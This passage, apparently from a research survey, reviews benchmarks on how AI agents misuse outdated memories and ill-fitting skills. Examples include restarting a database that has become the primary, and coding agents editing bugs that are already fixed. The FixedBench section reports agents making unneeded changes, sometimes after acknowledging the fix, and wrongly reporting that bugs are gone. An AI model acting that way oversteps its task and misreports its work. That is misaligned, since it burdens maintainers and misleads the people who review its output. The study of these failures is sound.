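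A designer can add part of the state to the query, such as the fact that db-2 is the primary. This can change the score, but the agent has to find out the server's role first. The search also still ranks notes by resemblance, so a query that mentions a primary will favour notes that mention one, including a note that recommends restarting it.

### Facts with several versions

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often similarity search picks the wrong version of a real fact. It uses 892 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records the years in which each version of a fact was true. Each fact, such as an athlete's team or the holder of an office, changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. The benchmark turns every version into a sentence and feeds the sentences to a memory system in chronological order. It then asks for the current value, in a question that names the subject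 but none of the possible answers. The correct answer is the value Wikidata gives for the final year, so it doesn't depend on any retrieval system.

On the 468 facts reserved for testing, cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions, the current version first for 46.4%, and the wrong fact first for only 0.6%. Nine in ten of these facts had just two versions, so picking a version at random would have done about as well once the search had found the right fact.

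The simplest fix is to put the newer of the two most similar sentences first. This doubled the share of questions for which the current version ranked first, to 92.5%. But an agent usually reads several results, so Murshed also gave the top five sentences to two language models, both now well out of date, and scored their answers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Current version first | Qwen2.5-14B correct, no dates | GLM-4.6 correct, no dates | Correct with years shown (Qwen / GLM) |
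|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 / 95.7 |
| Newer of the top two first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 / 94.4 |
| New version overwrites the old | 97.2 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.9 / 97.0 |

The reordering made Qwen's answers much worse. The old version was still among the five sentences, and without dates the model couldn't tell which was newer. Its answers depended heavily on the order of the sentences. When Murshed reversed that order, the fix went from losing 22.9 points to gaining 13.9. Showing the year of each sentence removed nearly all of the problem, provided the years are right.

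Another comparison isolates the effect of leaving old versions in memory. Two methods returned the same first sentence for every question, but only one deleted replaced versions. Qwen answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the deletions and 32.7% without them. A test of only the top result would have scored the two methods equally.

Overwriting requires the memory system to recognise that two sentences describe the same fact, which is easy when both use the full name. When later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the overwriting method in the table fell from 97.2% to 16.9% because it relied on exact names. A method that overwrites whatever is sufficiently similar, as many memory products do, fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Approximate name matching, applied both when storing a sentence and when reading the question, reached 83.1%. Notes about db-2 would have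 the same problem if some called it "the standby" or "the orders replica".

A system can also detect that a fact has changed but ignore the change when it searches. Murshed ran several memory systems on 150 of the facts. One of them, Graphiti, marked the old statement as invalid in 157 of 179 replacements. Its default search ignored these marks and put the current version first 34.7% of the time. A search that used the marks did so 83.3% of the time.

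### Changes that no one announces

Each update in StaleBench states the new value outright, but in practice the evidence of a change is often a remark about something else. A log entry might record that db-2 became the primary without mentioning the March runbook, even though the change makes the runbook's restart dangerous. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. In its main example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg.

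STALE has 400 such scenarios, with the old and new remarks placed in long histories of unrelated conversation. In some, both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In others, the change affects the old belief only through its consequences, as with the broken leg. Each scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in total. The best model tested was Gemini-3.1-pro, which Google has since replaced, with 55.2% correct overall:

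| Type of question | Example | Same attribute | Through consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92.0% | 69.0% |
| Takes the old belief for granted | Plan maintenance for the bike the user rides daily | 30.0% | 14.0% |
| Depends on the new situation without mentioning it | Suggest a commute for this week | 71.0% | 55.0% |

The model usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it directly, but often accepted requests that assumed it was still true. Qwen3.5-27B likewise identified 76.0% of outdated beliefs about a single attribute, but accounted for the change in only 39.0% of ordinary requests. An agent might therefore answer correctly that db-2 is now the primary, then carry out an instruction to "restart the replica db-2". Lin and colleagues found a similar gap in SafeActBench between judging a proposed action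 and checking before taking one.

Memory systems often answer wrongly even when they retrieve the new evidence. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. For ordinary requests such as the commute plan, the new remark was among its top 20 results in 67.8% of cases, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. For questions that assumed the old belief was true, 99.0% of answers were wrong even when the new remark was retrieved. When the new remark first arrived, LightMem retrieved three memories to compare with it. These included the old one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. All five systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards that scored 8.7% on its own, so stronger models would probably make better use of the same evidence.

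The researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, scored 68.0% with that same weak model. When new information arrives, CUPMEM decides whether to keep each related memory active, replace it, or mark it stale or unresolved. It also searches for memories about other parts of the user's life that the change might indirectly affect. Most of the improvement came on the first two types of question. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored only 32.0% and 43.0%, below Gemini-3.1-pro, so deciding which memory is current did not ensure that the model planned accordingly.

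Some of the scenarios require a bold inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could have been travelling, so a careful assistant would ask.

### Tasks that only look alike

A memory can also mislead when nothing has changed since it was stored. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a request for everyone aged at least 18. An agent writes a database query with the condition `age > 18`, which leaves out people who are exactly 18, and the correction is `age >= 18`. A later request for everyone strictly above 18 looks almost identical, but applying the stored correction there would introduce an error. The correction is still right for the original request, so it isn't stale.

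COUNTERMEM, their memory system, tests each correction on a copy of the original state before storing it. It saves the correction with a description of the situation and a condition for reuse, such as that the request must include the boundary value. On a new task, it first discards records whose condition doesn't fit, then ranks the rest by

$$r_i = \text{sim}(\text{current task and state},\ \text{situation}_i) + 0.2\,u_i,$$

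where *u<sub>i</sub>* is between −1 and 1 and reflects whether earlier uses of record *i* helped. A small trained model then picks one of the top three records or none.

ReasoningBank stores general strategies from past attempts without a separate condition for when each applies. On 60 pairs of look-alike tasks, both ReasoningBank and COUNTERMEM nearly always retrieved a memory, but COUNTERMEM solved 49.8% of the tasks and ReasoningBank 36.4%. Using a memory made matters worse 11.8% of the time with COUNTERMEM and 27.6% of the time with ReasoningBank.

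The stored condition accounts for much of COUNTERMEM's advantage in avoiding harm. When Pu and colleagues removed only that field, from both the search filter and the model's input, harmful use rose from 11.8% to 34.2%. On ordinary tasks, it rose only from 4.2% to 6.1%. Similarity was thus a fairly safe guide on ordinary tasks, and the condition mattered most when similarity was misleading.

However, the look-alike test favours COUNTERMEM, because each generated task was kept only after a check confirmed that a stored condition was false. The test therefore leaves out cases like the March runbook, whose author didn't record the decisive condition.

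In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents valid corrections that belonged to other decisions. The agents, which ran on the 2025 open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, did about one point worse than with no memory. With properly matched corrections, they gained 18.5 points in one agent design and 8.2 in another. Testing a correction before storing it is evidently not enough if the agent then applies it to the wrong decision.

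Past successes can also make an impossible action look possible. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system that uses memories to predict what an action will do before the agent takes it. It retrieves the five past actions with the highest Jaccard scores, a measure of overlap. In one simulated household task, an agent that had to put two soap bottles in a cart proposed "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". The top memory was of taking soapbottle 1 from shelf 1, which had worked. If each word and number counts once, the two commands share four of seven distinct terms. One of the four is the number 1, which labels the bin in the proposed command but the bottle and shelf in the remembered one.

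The model predicted that the agent would pick up soapbottle 2, but the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The second memory retrieved showed the bottle at the bin, so the agent was looking in the right place and some other condition for the pickup was false. The model made the same error in a simulated science laboratory. Memories of successful wiring led it to predict that a connection would work, but the simulator didn't accept the command.

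Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a failure, so the cases don't show how common it is. Overall, the memories helped a great deal. With the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, they raised the share of household predictions that exactly matched the real result from 3.6% to 47.2%. Similar past actions are a good guide to what usually happens, but they can hide the one condition that makes the present case an exception.

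### Scoring suitability separately

Since a similarity score omits the state, a system can add a second score that includes it. In Synapse-Control, the system in which Huang and colleagues separate relevance from suitability, rules first shortlist up to five pieces of advice by their wording and the recent course of the task. A small classifier then reads the goal, up to five recent steps and the exact text of each suggestion, and estimates the probability that the suggestion is helpful, irrelevant or harmful. Only suggestions with a probability of being helpful above 0.90 can reach the agent. Their ranking depends mainly on

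$$v(c) = p(\text{helpful} \mid \text{state}, c) - p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{state}, c).$$

Unlike a similarity score, *v* can fall while the task and the advice stay the same. For example, it should fall once the shopping agent has selected the right colour. But the classifier has access only to what the agent has already seen, so if the agent never queried the role of db-2, the classifier would have no evidence of the failover either.

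Huang and colleagues tested the system with the small model Qwen3.5-9B on programming and online shopping tasks, with 1,308 attempts per method. The agent succeeded 270 times with Synapse-Control, 256 times with Sentry, and 208 times without advice. Sentry is an earlier system in which a model larger than the classifier writes a diagnosis of the problem before retrieving advice.

These totals reflect the whole system, so the researchers isolated the classifier's effect by replacing its suitability scores with plain word matching and leaving the rest unchanged. The agent's average scores were slightly higher without the classifier, at 50.99 against 49.80 for programming and 56.86 against 56.38 for shopping. The classifier did reduce the text the models had to process, by 11.2% for programming and 5.8% for shopping.

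One possible reason is that rules in both versions had already withheld advice when the agent showed no sign of needing it. Unsuitable advice was also rarely harmful in these tasks. Of the 2,398 suggestions a larger model labelled to train the shopping classifier, it marked 541 as irrelevant and only 88 as harmful. A suitability check might matter more where bad advice can take down a database, but this experiment doesn't test that.

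### Why not just prefer newer items?

Favouring recent items doesn't fully solve this problem. StaleBench is close to the best case for that rule, because its facts arrive in order and the newest statement is always the current one. Even there, the reordering fix put the current version first for only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more versions, because it compared only the two most similar sentences and the current one could be third. When Murshed shuffled the dates, the fix's overall result fell from 92.5% to 48.4%, hardly better than similarity alone. Overwriting doesn't depend on dates, but it does depend on the order of arrival. Its success rate fell from 97.2% to 48.6% when an old report arrived late for half of the facts.

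An old item may also be the one the agent needs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built 100 cases in which a fact changes, such as a user's move from Sydney to San Francisco. Each case has one question about the present, one that wrongly assumes the old fact and one about the past. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both answered the questions and graded the answers:

| Method | Present | Assumes the old fact | Past |
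|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 95% | 28% | 100% |
| Similarity plus recency | 100% | 39% | 95% |
| Rewriting old memories | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Favouring recent items solved the easy case, questions about the present, but did little for questions with a false assumption. Rewriting old memories destroyed the record needed for questions about the past, such as those an agent would have to ask when investigating last night's outage. PACMI keeps every memory and labels its status, follows links from a changed fact to the memories that depend on it, and checks whether the question assumes something outdated. The last check made the most difference; without it, errors on questions with a false assumption rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. The benchmark supplied the links between memories, which a real system would have to infer.

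Corrections and procedures don't expire just because time passes. When Pu and colleagues limited how many corrections COUNTERMEM could store, keeping the most recent ones scored 54.2, keeping a random selection scored 51.7, and keeping those with the best record of usefulness scored 65.3. A filter that drops old code has the same weakness, since old code is often still in use. Dates also wouldn't have helped with the age query or the soap bottle, where the misleading memory was not out of date.

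An item that has stopped applying can also start to apply again. Suppose someone adds a note after the failover that nobody should restart db-2, because it is the primary. A week later the team makes db-1 the primary again, and db-2 becomes a replica again. The March runbook is now usable, subject to its other preconditions, and the newer note is wrong. A rule that prefers the newer item would choose the note. Querying the role of db-2 would show which item applies, but an agent with hundreds of memories can't run a query for each and has to choose which to check.

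## Do agents load stored skills that do not fit the task?

The usual design for skills deliberately limits the information an agent has when choosing which ones to load. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description, followed by the procedure. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start of a task, the harness shows the agent only the names and descriptions. If a description looks useful, the agent loads the rest of that skill's SKILL.md, and it opens the other files as it needs them.

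Showing the agent only a skill's description at first keeps long instructions out of the model's input, but the agent then chooses a skill before reading the conditions inside. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample skill described only as being for the backends of applications that retrieve documents. Its body contains instructions to install certain packages, put code in a particular module and run the full test suite until everything passes. If the project has no such module, the agent discovers the mismatch only after loading the skill.

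Suppose the March runbook were a skill with the description "Use when replication delay passes 60 seconds". Even if the engineer had written in the body that the server must be a replica, the agent would pick the skill without seeing that line. Loading the skill only reads its text, so it does no damage unless the agent then follows the procedure despite that requirement.

### Do models notice whether a suitable skill is available?

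In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,400 tasks, including medical calculations, logic puzzles and programming. They wrote 636 skills that suit these tasks and mixed them into a library of 26,262 skills, most of them collected from the web. For each task, a keyword search picked 50 candidates. The model received their names and descriptions and could load a skill or continue without one. The table shows how often each model loaded at least one skill.

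| Model | Suitable skill among the 50 | No suitable skill among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 43.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 30.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama-8B | 73.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama-70B | 10.4% | 14.5% |

The smaller models loaded skills at roughly similar rates whether or not a suitable one was available. GPT-5.4 was ten times as likely to load a skill when a suitable one was available, and GLM-5.1 was five times as likely. Su and colleagues' summary, that agents load skills at similar rates in both situations, therefore roughly fits the smaller models but not these two, which newer versions have since replaced.

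However, the two columns cover different tasks, which probably exaggerates the gap. GPT-5.4 loaded a skill for 74.7% of medical calculations and 0.4% of logic puzzles. The search was also much better at finding the right skill for medical calculations, so some of the gap may come from the subject rather than from judgment about the candidate skills.

The strongest models' more common error was leaving a suitable skill unopened. Based on the published rates, GPT-5.4 loaded the right skill in about 35% of the tasks where it was available, and GLM-5.1 in about 41%. The rates were similar on tasks the models had failed without skills (37.0% and 38.0%, respectively), so they were not skipping skills only on tasks they could do unaided.

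Su and colleagues also required the six open models other than GLM-5.1 to pick one skill from the list. Under this rule, Llama-70B solved 59.2% of tasks, compared with 48.5% when loading was optional and 47.8% with no skills. The test favours forced choice because the candidates included a suitable skill for 84% of tasks. In a library that often has no suitable skill, the same rule would make the agent load a poor match.

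### Failing to load a skill that fits

The problem gets worse as a skill library grows. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested three open models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, on 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with skills written for them. The study kept those skills installed and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Each model ran every task three times.

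| Irrelevant skills added | Share of suitable skills loaded | Runs that loaded no skill | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Even with 1,000 irrelevant skills added, the agents loaded a skill that was not written for the task in only 7.19% of runs. But the added skills were a random sample from a skill market, with few close look-alikes, so this is little evidence of how agents would handle a library of similar skills, such as five runbooks for replication delay.

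The models could still pick out 73.9% of the suitable skills when asked only to choose from the full list, without doing the task. As in SafeActBench, the problem arose while they were working on the task. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task but opened only one.

The length of the list does not explain the decline. On a subset of ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents loaded 18.6% of suitable skills. When Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with placeholders of about the same length, the rate rose to 63.9%. Telling the agents to consider skills before starting raised the rate from 18.6% to only 44.6%.

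A strong model's success rate can hide a failure to load suitable skills. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, the share of suitable skills that Claude Opus 4.6 loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, yet the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. But if a skill includes an instruction to query a server's role before restarting it, an agent that completes the task without the skill may also skip the query.

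One remedy is to have a separate model call choose up to five skills before the agent starts. In a test with 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of tasks solved from 38.6% to 51.6%. But the list is then fixed, so it may lack a skill that becomes necessary halfway through.

### What happens when no skill was written for the task?

SkillsBench's skills are unusually helpful. For a task about finding flood days, they include the name of the data source, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gradually removed this help. They ran 84 of the tasks three times per condition, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in Qwen Code. In the harder conditions, the agent had to search a library of about 34,000 public skills and keep five.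 The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

| Condition | Claude | Kimi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Tailored skills, loading optional | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Search in a library that includes the tailored skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Search in a library without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

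In a sixth condition, the tailored skills sat among distractors that the agent's own search had found, and Claude's pass rate was 43.5%.

Without tailored skills, Claude stayed 3.0 points above its baseline, while Kimi fell 2.0 points below its baseline and Qwen 0.8. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring skills that don't help. The loading rates fit this explanation, since Claude loaded a skill in 16.3% of these runs, Kimi in 37.7% and Qwen in 54.8%. But with 252 runs per condition, the differences from the baselines amount to about eight, five and two runs, so chance could account for them. The advantage of tailored skills over general ones was much larger.

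General skills did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that has no tailored skills. Searching the same library raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. A language model grader also rated the retrieved skills as more relevant and complete for these tasks. The effect of general skills therefore seems to depend on whether the library covers the task.

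Adapting the available skills did not make up for missing ones. In one version, the agent tried the task, judged which skills had helped and rewrote them before its real attempt. This raised Claude's SkillsBench score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the library included skills tailored to the tasks. Without those skills, the score barely changed, from 38.4% to 37.9%.

### Are unsuitable skills what makes agents fail?

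Dong and colleagues provide the best evidence that choosing an unsuitable skill is not the main problem. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the harness OpenCode on SkillsBench and on a second benchmark of software tasks. For each task they compared runs that differed only in the available skill, and looked for cases in which one run failed while another, with a different skill or none, passed. They confirmed 125 such failures and gave each one a single cause:

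| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability mismatch | 2 | A skill for building applications leads the agent to treat work on a library as out of scope, so it doesn't create the required files |
| Environment mismatch | 13 | The agent tests its work against different software from what the evaluator uses |
| Task-implementation fault | 86 | A task asks for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent leaves out the multiplication by 100 |
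| Artifact misplacement | 24 | The agent writes a plausible file in the wrong folder |

Among the implementation faults, the agent got a required element wrong in 46 cases and left one out in 36. In the other four, the skill required so much preparation that the agent ran out of budget. Relevant skills can also mislead the agent. In one omission, the task required adjustable settings for both document search and the language model, but the skill's example showed only the search settings, and the agent copied it.

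The environment mismatches are closer to the runbook problem. In five, the skill relied on software that did not work in the task's environment. In the other eight, the skill led the agent to change the environment indirectly. One task was to add a module to a project that contained an old copy of openpyxl, a spreadsheet library. The agent found the old copy incompatible, installed a modern version elsewhere and tested its module against that. The evaluator used the project's copy, so the module failed. In the successful run, the agent repaired the old copy instead.

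The figure of 2 in 125 depends partly on how Dong and colleagues collected the cases. They added public skills only if the name and description closely resembled those of the benchmark's own skill, and the agent did not have to load them. Both choices keep out badly matched skills. The benchmarks also supply a fixed copy of each project, so changes like the failover to db-2 are unlikely.

"Applicability mismatch" here means that a skill's description was misleading about which tasks it covers. But a skill that assumes the wrong folder or software version is also inapplicable, as the March runbook was after the failover. Counting all the environment mismatches and misplaced files as well gives 39 of 125, or 31%. Some implementation faults might also count, since a default that suits one task can be wrong for the next, as with the look-alike tasks in COUNTERMEM. Even so, on the published labels,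 most failures came from carrying out the task badly with a skill on the right subject.

Of the 125 cases, 87 compare one skill with another. The researchers left out of this group any failure that also showed up against a run without skills, so in most of the 87 the agent had presumably failed without a skill too. Those cases would show that the other skill was better, not that this one did harm. Implementation faults make up 69 of the 87 cases, but only 17 of the 38 in which the agent succeeded without any skill. The evidence on skills that turned a success into a failure is therefore more evenly divided between implementation faults and other causes than the headline figure suggests.

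### What can the author of a skill state?

A skill can match a task's subject and still need something the task doesn't supply. Cheng and colleagues describe a task that involves cleaning laboratory results recorded in mixed units. The skill that ranked first for relevance converts medical units, but only if the user already knows each value's unit, and working that out was part of the task. The skill ranked second helps to spot values in the wrong unit and remove incomplete records.

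To find such gaps, the researchers had a language model break each task into its separate operations and compare them with what the skill provides. If a skill fully supports N<sub>F</sub> of a task's N operations, partly supports N<sub>P</sub> and conflicts with the task's constraints on N<sub>C</sub>, its score is

$$\frac{N_F + 0.5\,N_P - N_C}{N}.$$

A skill that fully supports one of four operations and does nothing for the others scores 0.25. The study used this score to rerank five public skills for each of 23 tasks. The table compares the pass rates of the skills that came first under each ranking.

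| Model and harness | No skill | First by relevance | First by supported operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.23% | 42.03% | 46.38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 28.99% | 40.58% | 44.93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.39% | 14.49% | 20.29% |

The gains look consistent, but each percentage comes from 69 runs, so the gains amount to three, three and four extra successes. The idea for the score also came from looking at these same tasks, so the score needs to be tested on new ones.

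The study goes on to recommend 17 practices for writing skills, based on comparisons of skills that worked with skills that didn't. Several concern applicability directly. Applied to the March runbook, they might produce the following:

| What to state | In the runbook |
|---|---|
| Supported case | A replica is over 60 seconds behind because its copying process has hung |
| Exclusions | The server is the primary, or heavy load is causing the delay |
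| Prerequisites | The other servers can carry the replica's queries; includes a command to check |
| Access | The agent may restart this server at this hour |
| Values to replace | "db-2" stands for whichever replica is behind |
| When to check again | Any failover between the checks and the restart |

Cheng and colleagues did not test these practices one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown. Where a skill's author puts each statement probably matters too. An exclusion in the body can't influence which skill the agent loads, though it can still stop the agent from following the skill after loading it. Putting the exclusion in the description lets the agent see it before choosing, but Liu, Chen and Zhang found that the descriptions of irrelevant skills discourage agents from loading the right ones, and longer descriptions might make this worse.

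Skill authors can also ask for too much. Dong and colleagues identified 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but a skill made the run much more expensive, and in 67 of these the main cause was excessive testing and checking. The same procedure also won't suit every agent. On 32 of the 87 tasks in Cheng and colleagues' full set, the skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. On an exam-scheduling problem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without skills, but ran out of time in all three with skills that recommended integer programming, a mathematical method for finding the best schedule.

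### Fit to the task and fit to the present state

A description can help an agent decide whether a skill suits the task, but whether the skill's preconditions currently hold is a separate question. The system in *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats these questions separately. It first retrieves skills by similarity. Rules in ordinary code then test each skill's declared scope against the task, and a language model judges whether the skill is applicable, not applicable or uncertain. The system discards a skill only if the model rejects it with a confidence of at least 0.8.

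The prompt instructs this model not to require that a skill's preconditions already hold. That makes sense at the start of a task. In one of the test environments, a simulated household, a skill for heating food is useful even before the agent has picked up the food. STRIPS also judged relevance without checking preconditions.

These filters greatly improved the success rate of a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, an old model that the researchers trained further on the household tasks. The agent succeeded in 71.9% of tasks with similarity search alone, 89.1% with the rules added and 95.3% with the language-model filter as well. During training, the language-model filter confidently rejected 29.6% of the skills that similarity search had retrieved, so skills on a similar subject were often unsuitable, at least in this setting.

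Skill-V stores preconditions, required steps and forbidden behaviour in a checklist. Ordinary code compares the checklist with the trajectory after the run. The checklist may be too loose if a run meets it but fails the task, or too strict if a run fails a check but completes the task. In either case, a language model proposes a correction, which the system accepts only if the corrected checklist does at least as well on earlier runs. One original checklist treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. The system raised the limit to three after a successful run broke this rule.

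This improves the skill for later runs but does not stop a bad action in the current one, whereas KUPAS MASTER checks before the action. In a simulated household, a failed attempt does little harm. In the online shop, the harm could be greater. Skill-V's first filter could correctly find that the runbook suits the task of fixing a replication delay, but the checklist could record that db-2 was not a replica only after the agent had restarted it.

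## What happens when coding agents trust outdated reports and inactive code?

One precondition for fixing a reported bug is that the bug still exists, but the report's author has no reason to write this down. A report can be accurate when a user files it and outdated by that evening because a developer fixed the bug as part of another change. If a coding agent then picks up the report, the report is still about the right files, but the code no longer needs to change.

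Such a mistake usually does less immediate damage than restarting a primary database. The agent works on a copy of the project, and someone can reject its edit or undo it later. But some teams now let agents submit changes without human review, and every unneeded edit adds code that somebody has to maintain.

### Bugs that someone has already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) introduces FixedBench, which measures how often agents make this mistake. It uses 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the developers' fix and tests that fail without it. Normally the agent has to write the fix, but FixedBench applies the developers' fix before the agent starts and still gives the agent the original report. The agent may add tests or edit comments and documentation,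 but any other change to the code counts as a failure.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B in four harnesses built by the models' own makers. The main test made checking easy because the project was ready to run and the fix was the most recent entry in its change history. The agents made unneeded changes in 35 to 65% of tasks, though newer models have since replaced all five.

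How often the agents left working code alone depended partly on how easy the evidence was to find. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. Without the change history and a working environment, these rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. When the project already contained a test for the reported bug, they rose to 72.7% and 70.0%. Even then, the agents edited working code in more than a quarter of tasks, although running that test would have indicated that the bug was gone.

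### Does it help to ask for a check?

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Instructions added to the report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the issue, then fix it and check the fix | 65.5% | 47.5% |
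| Abstain or Fix | Reproduce the issue; if it is no longer present, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking agents only to reproduce the issue before fixing it made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. One possible reason is that this prompt has no instruction for when the bug doesn't appear. The fourth prompt covers that case and makes "no change" a valid result. It also raised GPT-5.3 Codex's rate of correct abstention from 57.6% to 83.5% in Sorcar, an open-source harness. None of the prompts clearly reduced the share of real, unfixed bugs that the agents solved.

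ETH SRI, the research group at ETH Zurich behind FixedBench, got similar results in a separate run on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less famous projects. GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 24% of these tasks by default, 30% when asked to reproduce the bug first, and 77% when also told that it could abstain. Asking only for reproduction helped slightly in this run, so the harm it did to GPT-5.4 mini in FixedBench may not be general. In both runs, most of the gain came from telling the model it could abstain.

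### Bugs that are only partly fixed

The better prompt has a downside when an earlier fix was wrong. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks for which the weaker model GPT-5 nano had written a faulty patch and applied that patch before the agent started. The bug was still there, so leaving the code unchanged was now a mistake, which they call over-abstention.

| Model and prompt | Left the code alone | Fixed the bug |
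|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Issue | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Abstain or Fix | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Issue | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Abstain or Fix | 93.6% | 2.9% |

These bugs were hard to fix even without the faulty patch, with Sonnet solving only 27.3% of them and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%. But the patch reduced success far more than the choice of prompt did. The fall from 8.7% to 6.0% is about four bugs in 150, within the margin of error. By contrast, the same prompt prevented unneeded edits in 15.5% of the fully fixed tasks for Sonnet and 28.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

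That comparison may understate the harm of wrongly abstaining. An agent that follows the fourth prompt and wrongly abstains will also report that the bug is gone, and the maintainers may then close the report, which can do more harm than a redundant edit. The choice of prompt should therefore depend on how many of a project's open reports are fully fixed and how many only appear to be.

With the plain report, both models left the code alone more often when the fix was faulty than when it was correct. Sonnet did so 70.7% of the time with a faulty fix and 65.0% with a correct one, and GPT-5.4 mini 77.3% and 60.5%. The two sets of tasks differ, so these gaps mean little, but agents that could tell working code from broken code would have left the code alone far more often when the fix was correct. Both models seem to have reacted to signs that somebody had worked on the bug, without establishing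 whether the work had succeeded.

### Why do agents edit working code?

Gloaguen and colleagues call the tendency to make unneeded changes an action bias. They read 50 trajectories, defined ten kinds of behaviour and had GPT-5.4 look for them in Sonnet's runs. Its labels are approximate, since 80.5% of those it assigned matched human labels and it found 75.0% of those that humans assigned. The table covers the runs on fully fixed bugs with the plain report.

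| Behaviour | Runs that left the code alone | Runs with unneeded edits |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the change history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |
| Fixed something other than the reported bug | n/a | 87.1% |

So in about three quarters of the runs with unneeded edits, the agent never acknowledged that the bug was fixed. The remaining quarter, about 18 runs, is the clearest evidence of a bias towards acting, because the agent acknowledged the fix and edited the code anyway. ETH SRI describes one such run, in which the model GLM-5 found the earlier fix, then wrongly identified a bug in unrelated code and "repaired" it. FixedBench would count such an edit as a failure even if the second bug were real.

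Sonnet recognised that the bug was fixed about equally often under both prompts, in 79.5% of runs under Reproduce and 81.0% under Abstain or Fix. But it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs under Reproduce, compared with 80.5% under Abstain or Fix. The reproduction step showed the agent that the bug was fixed, and the extra sentence in Abstain or Fix let it act on that by leaving the code alone.

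More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention rose from 61.5% at the lowest effort setting to 65.8% at the highest, which is well within the margin of error. In the main experiment, the model scored 60.5%, also at the highest setting. The two runs at that setting therefore differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point difference between the lowest and highest settings.

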